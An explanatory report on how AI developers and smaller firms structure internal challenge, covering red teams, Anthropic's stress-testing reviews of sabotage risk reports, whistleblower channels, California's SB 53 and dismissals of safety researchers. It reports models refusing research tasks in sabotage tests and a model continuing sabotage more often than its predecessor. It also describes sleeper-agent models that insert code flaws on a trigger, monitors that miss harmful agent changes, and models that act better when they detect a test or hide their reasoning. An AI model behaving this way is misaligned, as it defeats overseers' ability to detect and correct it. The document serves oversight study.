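Six months later, the supplier announces that it will retire the rented model in 30 days. The engineer runs the old and new versions on the same 500 applications and gets different recommendations for 40 of them. She wants to pay an outside specialist $25,000 to find out why. The founder thinks this is unnecessary because the ratio between women and men has hardly moved. The outside director sides with him, on condition that he forecasts a ratio above 80 per cent in the first month of use. After about 75,000 applications, the ratio is 86 per cent, and the log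 also records that the founder's forecast about the ratio was correct.

### Substitutes for separate lines

The engineer in the example is a peer from another team, usually the least expensive kind of reviewer for a firm. She knows the product and can find the test records herself. But she has reason to be gentle, because the founder's team may review her code next month and she has lunch every day with the people whose launch she is delaying.

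Shared equity makes this worse. If she owns 0.5 per cent of the company and the large contract would add $8 million to its value, the launch is worth $40,000 to her. The company can hardly take her shares back, but it can declare them in the log, avoid tying her bonus to the launch date, and send the riskiest decisions to someone who owns no shares.

A company could also rotate the job of challenger every three months so that no one is permanently seen as a nuisance. Each challenger might run a premortem, in which colleagues imagine that the launch has failed and explain why. But the job loses an experienced challenger at each rotation. Someone two weeks into the job might have accepted the founder's explanation about relevant experience. Colleagues who take turns may also be lenient with one another.

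A paid outside reviewer can bring skills that nobody in the company has, and she has no friendships there to influence her judgement. But if the founder chooses her, decides what she sees and can replace her next year, she depends on him almost as much as an employee does. Samwald and colleagues define an independent outsider as someone who does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and who reaches conclusions free from its control. A consultant who earns half her income from one start-up would not meet that definition. It would help if the outside director chose her and the company paid her fee in advance. Someone inside the company also has to understand her report well enough to act on it.

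A small firm can easily keep a written decision log. NIST suggests documenting, among other things, the business reason for a system, its assumptions and limitations, the alternatives considered and the test results. A log makes it harder for people to change their story later, but it cannot stop a release. If the founder writes it after the meeting, he will tend to record the objections he has answered and forget the others. The reviewer should therefore enter her objections before the meeting, in a file that the founder cannot edit.

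Someone also has to hear appeals, and small companies often turn to an investor or adviser. BIS, the Basel institution that serves central banks, publishes a definition of an independent bank director that excludes anyone whose objective judgement is impeded by undue influence, including from ownership. An investor with a fifth of the shares would struggle to meet that standard when a delay might lose the company its largest customer. But investors also fear discrimination lawsuits, and founders usually listen to their investors. An adviser without shares is more independent, though founders can ignore an adviser much more easily.

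### A founder who is both developer and judge

In this firm, the founder designed the scoring method, whereas the chief executive of a large company has rarely written the code in dispute. An objection to the method is therefore also a criticism of the founder's work, and he may be the person who rules on it. He should argue for the release as its developer and let someone else rule on the objection.

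A founder who controls the board could still abolish the whole procedure at any time. He can bind himself by promising customers, in their contracts, that someone who did not build the software will test each release. Dropping the review would then breach 60 contracts. If he refuses to make any such promise, his staff must rely on his continued willingness to keep the review.

### Whether culture can replace structure

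Many founders would say that a team of 25 doesn't need these structures because everyone talks to everyone. NIST gives them some support by presenting risk culture as an alternative for organisations too small for three lines of defence. Its references for this part of the guidance include *Responsible Machine Learning* (2020), by Patrick Hall, Navdeep Gill and Benjamin Cox.

A small company whose founder welcomes bad news would gain little from having a separate department for each of the three lines of defence. Staff can tell the founder about a problem within minutes, and the founder can stop a launch the same afternoon. At a large developer, the same news might take several meetings to reach the person in charge.

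But the culture of a small company depends heavily on its founder, so it is weakest when the founder is wrong. In the example, everyone could have been honest and friendly and still have accepted his explanation about experience, because he knew the most and no one had the job of checking it. Culture is also hard to verify, partly because people still disagree about how to define it, as participants recognised in the review behind *Supervisors on Supervision*, a draft report by Starling Insights. A customer can't easily check a start-up's claim that it has a strong safety culture, but can check whether it has a named reviewer, and can ask when she last delayed something and whether she still works there.

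A small company can rely on culture instead of separate departments, but it still needs a particular person with the duty to check work and the right to delay it. Effective challenge depends on that authority, which is part of the organisation's structure even when only one person holds it.

### Dependence on another company's model

The start-up in the example knows little about how its supplier trained the rented model. The supplier may have carefully tested whether the model would help with weapons, but not how it ranks accountants. The Federal Reserve advises banks that buy models to validate them even when the seller withholds the code and data, and to keep monitoring their results. Its guidance does not cover generative AI, but the advice suits a hiring company because the engineer could find the problem with career breaks without seeing inside the model.

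She has almost no influence over the supplier, though, which is unlikely to change a model for a customer with 25 staff. The start-up therefore needs to be able to change its own software, switch suppliers or stop. It should try to negotiate a notice period longer than 30 days, since a proper comparison and an outside review could easily take six weeks.

Renting a model also creates a risk that no single customer can see. If ten hiring companies use the same model and it undervalues people who have been ill, an applicant may be rejected for ten jobs for the same bad reason, while each company may regard the effect as small. Reviewers at these companies could share test cases without sharing customers' data, which would cost much less than ten separate investigations.

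### When size is no longer an excuse

A company should weigh the cost of a reviewer against all the harm that review would prevent, not against its own budget, because much of that harm may fall on other people. Suppose a part-time reviewer and occasional outside help cost $120,000 a year. Without them, there is a 5 per cent chance each year of a fault that costs applicants and the company $10 million in total. Review halves that chance, which prevents an expected $250,000 of harm a year, about twice what it costs. If the company would bear only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, review would save it an expected $25,000 a year, and the other $95,000 it spent would appear wasted.

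A small firm may be excused from separating development and approval unless a mistake could seriously harm people who have no say in the decision and little chance of noticing the fault. Job applicants are in this position, since they seldom learn why software ranked them low. If the 25-person company wrongly turned down 1 per cent of applicants, that would be 9,000 people a year. The person who built the scoring method should not approve its release, though the company does not need a risk department.

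A small team can also build a far more dangerous system. Twelve people might adapt a freely available model to find flaws in the software that runs power stations, and a two-week review by a friendly engineer from another team would not be an adequate check. The team would need qualified outsiders with full access to the system and the power to postpone its release. If they cannot arrange that, they could restrict the tool to a few vetted users or hand the project to an organisation with the staff to control it. NIST recommends policies for retiring AI systems early when their risks exceed an organisation's ability to reduce them, and small teams will reach that point sooner than large ones.

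## Critics and red teams appointed to test decisions

The engineer at the 25-person hiring company reviewed releases alongside her ordinary work. A larger developer can employ people whose main task is to look for flaws. These critics may challenge a plan, a system, or the evidence that the system is safe. Each job requires different information and a different kind of answer.

### Plans, systems and evidence

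Suppose an AI company wants to let its coding agent, an AI system that writes software by itself, change the company's code without an engineer's approval. A separate AI model, the monitor, would read each change and block any that looked harmful. Before deciding, the company appoints a devil's advocate, a red team and a reviewer of the evidence.

The devil's advocate receives the proposal and the reasons behind it, then writes the strongest case she can for a different decision, whether or not she believes it. She might argue that engineers who no longer read the agent's changes will soon lose the ability to judge them. The executive responsible for the decision has to answer her before making it.

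The red team attacks the system. It receives working copies of the agent and the monitor, written limits on what it may touch, and a fixed period such as ten days. It lists the failures it caused in enough detail for others to reproduce them. The engineers responsible for the agent must fix each failure or explain why they won't, and the red team then tries again.

Red teams also need to report when they learn little from a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) that two of Anthropic's models often refused the research tasks in its sabotage tests. A model that refuses a task gives testers little evidence of how it would behave if it accepted.

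The reviewer of the evidence attacks the argument that the system is safe. She receives that argument and the test records behind it, and she may question the people who ran the tests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes such a review, which it calls an alignment stress test. The critics pick a property that the safety argument depends on and search for situations in which that property fails. The paper calls these critics a red team too, so a company should state in writing what it wants them to attack.

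In the invented case, the safety argument depends on the monitor catching 95 per cent of harmful changes. The engineers tested it on 100 harmful changes they wrote themselves. The reviewer notices that all 100 are short, while the agent often writes long ones. She has a colleague prepare 60 longer examples, and the monitor catches 39, or 65 per cent. If the agent made ten harmful changes a month, the company should expect three or four to get through at that rate, compared with about one every two months if the engineers' figure were right.

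Whoever wrote the safety argument now has to withdraw the claim, narrow it or produce better evidence. The executive who relies on the argument should see both the criticism and the reply, but can't treat the absence of further criticism as proof of safety, because the reviewer may have missed the situation that matters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests giving critics unrealistic advantages to make the test more conservative, but stress tests are still better at revealing weaknesses than at ruling them out.

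### Experiments on assigned dissent

Most of the experimental evidence on appointed critics concerns devil's advocates. In a typical study, *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, participants read about a company and recommended a strategy for it. Some received only an expert analysis, while others had the help of a devil's advocate or of dialectical inquiry, in which someone builds a rival plan from opposite assumptions. The study also had a control group.

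Early studies of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry produced conflicting results. *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* (Schwenk, 1989) pooled them to settle a dispute over which method worked better. In a broader meta-analysis in 1990, Schwenk concluded that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than unchallenged expert advice. A later paper, *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk), summarised past research as showing that both methods improved on unchallenged expert advice.

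Pooling studies can't repair faults in their design. Schweiger and Finger (1984) found signs that the order in which participants saw the material affected the results, and questioned how earlier researchers had implemented devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry, but took longer. The researchers also divided the groups by how complex their members' thinking was, which left only about six groups for each combination of method and complexity.

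The psychologist Charlan Nemeth studied whether it matters if a critic is sincere. In one experiment, described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), each participant considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and learned that two others also favoured a low sum. In some groups, a third person argued for a high sum. The participant believed either that this was his real opinion or that the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. The researchers scripted the same arguments for both cases, so only his apparent sincerity differed. Participants who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons to support their original view.

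*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with a devil's advocate by measuring the quantity and quality of the solutions that participants produced. Some participants knew that the advocate agreed with the position he had to argue, some knew that he disagreed with it, and some did not know his opinion. The sincere dissenter did better than the advocate in all three cases, so uncertainty about the advocate's opinion does not seem to explain the difference. Being told to dissent seems to have weakened the advocate's argument even when he believed it.

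Nemeth argues in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that real disagreement stimulates people to think, whereas they cannot properly argue with someone who is pretending. Varol (2018), a popular account of the research, reports little difference in original thinking between groups with an appointed devil's advocate and groups with no dissenter.

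Schwenk's and Nemeth's findings can both hold because the experiments measured different things. In the strategy studies, the advocate supplied criticism that participants might not have thought of. Nemeth's team held the arguments constant and changed only what people believed about the person making them. An appointed critic may therefore help by finding new objections, but persuade fewer people than a colleague who volunteered the same objections.

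A company can allow for both effects by giving the job to someone who already doubts the plan and letting her say which of her objections she believes. It also helps if she brings evidence. The engineers could dismiss a speech about the monitor's weaknesses as part of her job, but they would find it harder to dismiss 21 harmful changes that the monitor let through.

### The premortem and the 30 per cent claim

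In a premortem, team members imagine that their plan has failed and explain why, so everyone acts as a critic. A junior engineer can point out a weakness without seeming disloyal, because the exercise requires her to.

Gary Klein, the psychologist who popularised the method, wrote in Harvard Business Review in 2007 that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. He cited a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, *Back to the Future*. They asked people to explain past and future events, some certain and some only possible, and compared the number and kind of reasons people gave. Certainty about the outcome affected those reasons more than whether the event was in the past or the future.

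The experiments do not support Klein's word "correctly", because the researchers did not score whether the reasons were right. A team that lists 13 reasons for failure instead of 10 has produced 30 per cent more reasons, but it has learned nothing from the extra three if they could never happen.

A premortem is still worth doing because it takes a team only an hour, but nobody has to respond to the list it produces. In the coding-agent case, someone might write that the monitor failed on long changes. Unless a named person then has to test this, the team may feel that it has dealt with a risk it has only mentioned.

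### Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team

Anthropic has a standing team that reviews evidence of safety. Its leader describes the work in an undated talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*. When other staff finish a report on a model's capabilities or safeguards, the team, which he calls a "second line of defense", looks for flaws in it. It sends its feedback to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The team's leader also invites anyone with concerns about Anthropic's safety practices to bring them to him.

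The team also does research, much of it on models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. Some of these "sleeper agents" inserted security flaws into code when the prompt indicated that it was the following year, and ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour. Reviewers can use such models to test a safety argument. If the same reasoning would have led them to conclude that a sleeper agent was safe, the argument is too weak.

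The most fully documented review was of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025), which assessed whether Claude Opus 4 might take harmful actions of its own accord that contributed to a later catastrophe. The report concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review for the stress-testing team, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote an external one.

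The argument in the report itself (Anthropic, 2025) rested largely on the claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted between conversations. The stress-testing team could read all the text Anthropic redacted from the public version, and Anthropic asked for its opinion on the redactions. The team had separately reported on the evidence that Opus 4 fell below an important threshold for autonomy.

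*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk by one of the risk report's authors, describes the internal review. The review team checked the facts, did its own analysis of many of the results and wrote a critique. It disagreed with some of the report's framing but accepted the conclusion. Bowman and colleagues did not accept every criticism. They thought more discussion could have settled some of the disagreements with the two review teams, but chose to publish before everyone agreed.

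Publishing unresolved disagreements is good practice, because a critic who must reach consensus can lose an argument by running out of time. Bowman and colleagues also say that the drafting and the two reviews led them to substantially revise their views of how a model might cause harm, and supported changes in training. The report lists further safeguards that Anthropic could add, such as an automatic system that monitors most internal use of its models and can stop suspicious actions. Anthropic thought this could reduce the risk more than tenfold.

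The public record gives more detail about what METR changed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that an earlier version had raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the final version had 9 and 3. Some of these were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 had gone. METR had also read a draft of the stress-testing team's review, which made it harder for the company to hide an internal objection.

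Anthropic acknowledged that internal miscommunication about Opus 4's training became clear only when METR asked about it. The report relied partly on the reasoning that Opus 4 writes out before it answers. But some of the model's training had probably discouraged it from revealing harmful information there, so harmless-looking reasoning was weaker evidence of good intentions than it seemed. Anthropic had moved away from this kind of training in newer models, and said that working with METR helped speed up some changes.

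An internal team with access to technical staff might have been expected to find this first. Knowing less may have helped METR, because it sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including some that Anthropic's own staff may have taken for granted. The lesson for internal critics is to ask for written confirmation of what they believe they already know.

The pilot was an easy test of the critics' power because people were already using Opus 4 and Anthropic's policy did not yet require such a report for it. Nobody had to give up a release because of the review. The stakes were higher in 2026, when Anthropic prepared a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 to comply with its safety framework. It again gave the stress-testing team the removed text, but planned to publish the report shortly after the launch. A company can still restrict a model after a review that finishes post-launch, but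 by then customers depend on it.

METR again read a draft of the internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR (2026) disagreed mainly about how likely Anthropic's alignment assessment was to detect bad behaviour if there was any. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in real use.

The same question came up over Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Anthropic judged the overall risk very low but higher than for previous models, and thought it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, challenged Anthropic's claim that its assessment would probably have detected consistent harmful goals. In tests by UK AISI, Mythos Preview continued sabotage at roughly twice the rate of Opus 4.6, although the institute warned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

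By August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A company whose appointed critics approved every decision would find it hard to publish that change. But more capable models could have led Anthropic to the same conclusion without internal criticism, and the published ratings do not show who argued for the change.

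### The powers an appointed critic needs

Older studies of ethics staff in technology companies describe what happens to critics who have a job title but little authority. Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). Much of the practitioners' work was reactive, and their companies' measures of success often took little account of it. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Ali and colleagues, draws on 25 interviews. Ethics staff had to win over product teams that cared more about launches, reorganisations broke up the relationships the staff had built, and those who pushed hard did so at personal risk.

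*It's about Power* (Widder and colleagues, 2023) looked more broadly at software engineers with ethical concerns, using 115 survey responses and 21 interviews. Many engineers felt unable to change what troubled them, and worries about money or immigration status made it harder to object. People who agree to such interviews may be more frustrated than their colleagues. The studies also describe technology companies in general, mostly before frontier developers adopted safety frameworks.

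The stress-testing team has a more secure position than many of the people in those studies because Anthropic's safety framework requires internal review. Still, five powers largely determine whether an appointed critic can influence a decision.

An appointed critic needs to be involved early, while changes are still easy to make. But she may then help to design the test and become attached to it, so someone else should do the final review.

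Critics' access to evidence matters as much as timing, because a summary of the monitor's results would not have shown that all 100 examples were short. Anthropic's decision to show the stress-testing team unredacted text is a good minimum. A company should also give critics the raw test records and the right to interview the people who produced them.

The people a critic challenges should have to answer in writing by a deadline. They might have five working days to accept each finding or explain why they reject it, and their reply would go to the decision-maker. Under Anthropic's current policy, internal criticism of a risk report also goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so an executive who overrules a critic knows that others will read the objection.

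A critic also needs the power to delay a decision or take it to someone more senior. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before using Mythos Preview more widely as an agent inside the company, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. A day is long enough to run existing tests and read the worst results, but it would not have been long enough to write 60 new examples and investigate why the monitor missed a third of them. The critic should therefore be able to extend the delay when she finds a problem.

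An appointed critic needs the same protection of pay and promotion as other risk staff. If critics usually return to research after two years, the company could agree the terms of their return before they start. Retaliation is a greater danger for staff who object unasked, but an appointed critic will also notice if her predecessor's career stalled.

In the earlier correction formula, these powers mainly raise the chance that someone reports a fault and acts on it. The ethics staff in the older studies often knew what was wrong.

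### Theatre, absorption, delay and vetoes

Nemeth's experiments strengthen the earlier complaint that challenge can be just for show, because a devil's advocate can leave people better at defending what they already believed. A ritual debate before every launch might therefore be worse than none. The risk is smaller when the critic challenges evidence, because the objection can lead to a test that might prove either side wrong.

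Critics can also grow too close to the people they review, as risk staff in banks have done. The stress-testing team faces this risk because it studies models that misbehave, and the 2025 risk report cited two exercises with such models as evidence that Anthropic's audits work. If the reviewers had helped to build those models, they would have been judging evidence they had reason to trust. Using both internal and outside reviewers is a sensible response by Anthropic, because METR, an outside reviewer, did not have to keep working with the people it questioned.

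Even independent reviewers may focus so closely on the written argument that they overlook ordinary operations. The Next Web reports that Anthropic let 133 million exchanges with contractors run without its bioweapon filters over eleven months. A reviewer could confirm that a filter worked well in tests and never learn that it was not applied to one group of users. She should ask for a list of every route by which people reach the model and sample the records from each. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can call for an external review of Anthropic's risk report. The AI commentator Zvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August report and recommended that it do so next time.

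The objection about delay is stronger. Anthropic finished its main draft of the 2025 report on 20 August and the final version on 26 October, 67 days later, which is about three-fifths of the estimated 110 days between a developer's major releases. Anthropic deliberately put completeness ahead of speed, and a later review could reuse much of the work. The company also specified when a new model would be similar enough for the same argument to cover it. Opus 4.1 qualified, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. Rules like these let critics focus on models that have changed in ways that matter, provided that developers do not decide alone which models those are.

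A critic with a permanent veto may become too cautious, because she will be blamed for an accident but not for blocking a useful product. Developers may also become careless if they can say that she approved the release. Both problems shrink if she can only delay a release, has to name the evidence that would satisfy her, and leaves the final decision to an executive who is accountable for the result. A critic who is wrong nine times out of ten may still prevent more harm than her delays cause, but her colleagues will remember the false alarms, so the company should also record the harm that would have followed if it had ignored her correct warning.

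## Employees who raise concerns, and how companies respond

Most people who notice a fault in an AI system were not assigned to look for one. In a hypothetical case, a data engineer at a large AI developer is clearing out old files when she finds 180 of the 400 questions from a bioweapons test in the new model's training data, each paired with a refusal. The model refused 99 per cent of the test questions, and the company plans to publish that figure when it releases the model in three weeks. If the model memorised the questions it was trained on, the figure is weak evidence of how it would respond to new ones. The engineer's manager approved the training data. She could tell him, tell someone else, or say nothing.

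### Why people keep quiet

Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, compared eight hospital units for *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). She expected the better-run units to make fewer drug errors, but their recorded error rates were higher. A second researcher, who did not know these results, observed the units and found that staff differed widely in how openly they discussed mistakes. Edmondson concluded that the better-run units were probably reporting more of their errors, not making more.

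Eight units is a very small sample, and nobody knew the true number of errors. But the effect is easy to illustrate. If one unit makes 20 errors and reports 80 per cent of them, and another makes 40 and reports 25 per cent, the first will have 16 errors on record and the second 10. A hospital that rewarded low numbers would reward the unit that made more errors, and an AI company that rewarded teams for having few recorded safety incidents could do the same.

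Edmondson later studied this openness as psychological safety, a shared belief that a team is safe for interpersonal risk-taking. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), she surveyed 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety asked for feedback and discussed errors more often, and teams that did so performed better. The survey cannot rule out the reverse explanation, that success makes people feel safe.

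Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85 per cent recalled at least one time when they had felt unable to raise a concern with a boss. Their most common reason was fear that others would think badly of them. Some also expected that speaking up would change nothing.

It doesn't necessarily help if several people know about a problem. Suppose five people have noticed that the test data overlaps with the training data, and each has a 20 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one of them will report it. If each person's chance drops to 8 per cent because they leave it to the others, the chance of at least one report falls to 34 per cent.

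The fear of annoying a manager is often realistic. *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Ethan Burris, 2012) compared employees who challenge current practice with those who speak up in support of it. In one field study and two experiments, managers rated the challengers as worse performers and were less willing to endorse their ideas. They also saw the challengers as less loyal and more threatening, which helped to explain the lower ratings. The challengers in the field study may really have been worse at their jobs, but the experiments make that explanation less likely because Burris controlled how the employees spoke.

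The engineer could soften her message by offering to write 200 new test questions. Her manager might prefer that, but he might also treat it as an idea for next year.

### How a speak-up channel works

A speak-up channel lets staff report a concern outside their own management chain. Suppose an engineer fills in a web form run by an outside firm, stating what she saw, where the evidence is, who else knows and whether anything will happen soon. She receives a case number and a password, which let the intake officer question her without learning her name. Because a release is coming up, the officer opens the case that day.

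The details of a concern can reveal who raised it, even when the name is left out. Only four people have opened that folder this month, and the manager could easily find out who they are. The officer therefore doesn't mention the folder and instead has the company compare all its safety tests with the training data, and the results show the overlap. This takes two days longer than asking about one file, but it protects the engineer.

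The investigator works for internal audit, so he does not report to the head of research, who promised the release date. He first secures copies of the records so that nobody can alter them, then asks two biologists to write 200 new questions. The model refuses 91 per cent of them and gives dangerous answers to the other 18.

After five working days, the engineer logs in and reads that the investigator has confirmed the overlap and is running a new test. Without that message, she might reasonably have concluded that the company was ignoring her and gone to a journalist. Feedback is just as important when the reporter is wrong. If the model had refused 199 of the new questions, the company should have told her the result and explained its reasoning, which would have made her more likely to trust the channel next time.

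The head of research accepts the new figure but wants to release the model anyway and fix it within a month. The investigator disagrees and, without needing his permission, takes the matter to the board's safety committee, which postpones the release.

Retaliation may come long after a report and is rarely obvious. For example, a manager who guesses that an engineer made a report may give her a poor rating months later. If she gave the intake officer her name, the officer can check her pay, rating and duties after six and twelve months. The officer can also quietly review any proposal to dismiss someone who reported a concern in the past year. A report should not protect someone who would have lost her job anyway, so the officer has to find out how the company treated employees who behaved the same way but did not report a concern.

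Some evidence suggests that companies benefit from internal reporting channels. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch used records from a large provider of reporting systems and found that companies whose staff reported more had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer serious lawsuits. This may be because well-run companies both encourage more reports and break fewer laws, but the result is hard to reconcile with the common belief that many reports are a sign of a badly run company.

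### California's SB 53

California gave some of these protections legal force in January 2026, when the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect. It covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies may not use a contract or policy to prevent a covered employee from making certain disclosures, or retaliate against the employee for making them.

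A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. That term covers only risks such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, where one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

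The employee may disclose what she knows to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside assessors.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding anyone the report accuses. A quarterly summary could come too late for a release three weeks away, so a company needs a faster route for urgent cases.

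An employee who sues must show that her disclosure contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. This demanding standard gives companies a strong incentive to record their reasons before they dismiss anyone who has raised a concern.

The data engineer might not be a covered employee, because her job is to look after data. An older California law, which protects any employee who reports what she reasonably believes is a breach of the law, might help her, since SB 53 forbids developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk and the company was about to publish the 99 per cent figure. But she would need a lawyer to confirm that she was protected, and most people in her position would want to know before reporting anything.

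### What companies publish

SB 53 requires developers to explain these rights to covered staff but not to publish their internal procedures, so outsiders can compare only the parts that companies have published. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in 2024, offers an anonymous hotline and prohibits retaliation. Anthropic's published reporting process, described earlier, is for reports that the company has broken its own safety framework. In 2024 Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of a company, in ways that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Google's company-wide code of conduct bans retaliation but was not written for AI risks.

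Anthropic and OpenAI differ more in their rules on talking to outside assessors. Anthropic tells its employees to share information with METR except in listed categories, including model architectures, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. OpenAI instead starts with a list of people approved to talk to assessors. If an employee who is not on the list approaches Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. An employee who is unsure what she can share can look up the exceptions at Anthropic, but may have to ask at OpenAI.

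### Google, 2020 to 2021

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team and left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Google had told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for staying and offered to agree a leaving date if Google would not meet them. Google said it was accepting her resignation immediately, while Gebru said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper had not gone through review in time and had ignored relevant research. Her supporters thought Google was using the review process to suppress criticism of a profitable technology.

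In February 2021 Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell. It said she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. According to press reports, she had been using software to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

An employee who believes that her company is mistreating a colleague needs evidence, and collecting it may break the company's rules on handling information. If it does, the company can cite a real violation for dismissing her, whatever its motive. Outsiders can judge the motive better if they know whether the company usually dismisses people for that violation.

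### OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 letter

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He had earlier sent the board a memo about weak security, and he said HR formally warned him for doing so, according to thezvi's newsletter issue *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

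A month later, Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that people who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that he had not known about the clause and that it embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, with similar terms. OpenAI released former staff from the promise.

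In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that the letter urged companies to support "a culture of open criticism" and not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signatories also wanted a way to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline.

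Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the letter gave few details about the risks themselves. CASMI's *The Open Letter*, a commentary from a research centre at Northwestern University, criticised the signatories for concentrating on legal agreements rather than dangers such as misinformation or loss of control. This criticism is a little unfair, because people bound by confidentiality agreements cannot easily describe what they have seen. But the lack of detail is a real weakness, because readers could not judge whether the hidden information was alarming.

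SB 53 later granted some of what the signatories wanted, including the anonymous internal channel, but not protection for going public as a last resort.

### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal. Before joining the company, Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Wang and leaders at OpenAI and other developers were co-authors. The paper argued that companies should preserve this way of seeing how AI agents make decisions.

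In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid these designs. Balesni circulated it inside OpenAI, and by August he and others had written a similar one. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, got permission to speak to Greenblatt about it, and removed company secrets before sending it to him.

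Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. The Hindustan Times article describes friction over the work. Mia Glaese, a vice-president at OpenAI, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' records, and Korbak talked with him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

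Wang was a programme manager on the safety team and had signed a petition asking the US government to slow AI development. All three had been outspoken in public. Korbak wrote in a post, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened a leak investigation within weeks. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says that the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see their Signal messages with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set those chats to delete messages automatically. About a week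 later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

The researchers say OpenAI gave them different explanations, none in writing. Korbak says the company told him he had communicated with METR in the wrong way, without saying what he had done or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express (2026) quotes in full. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking.

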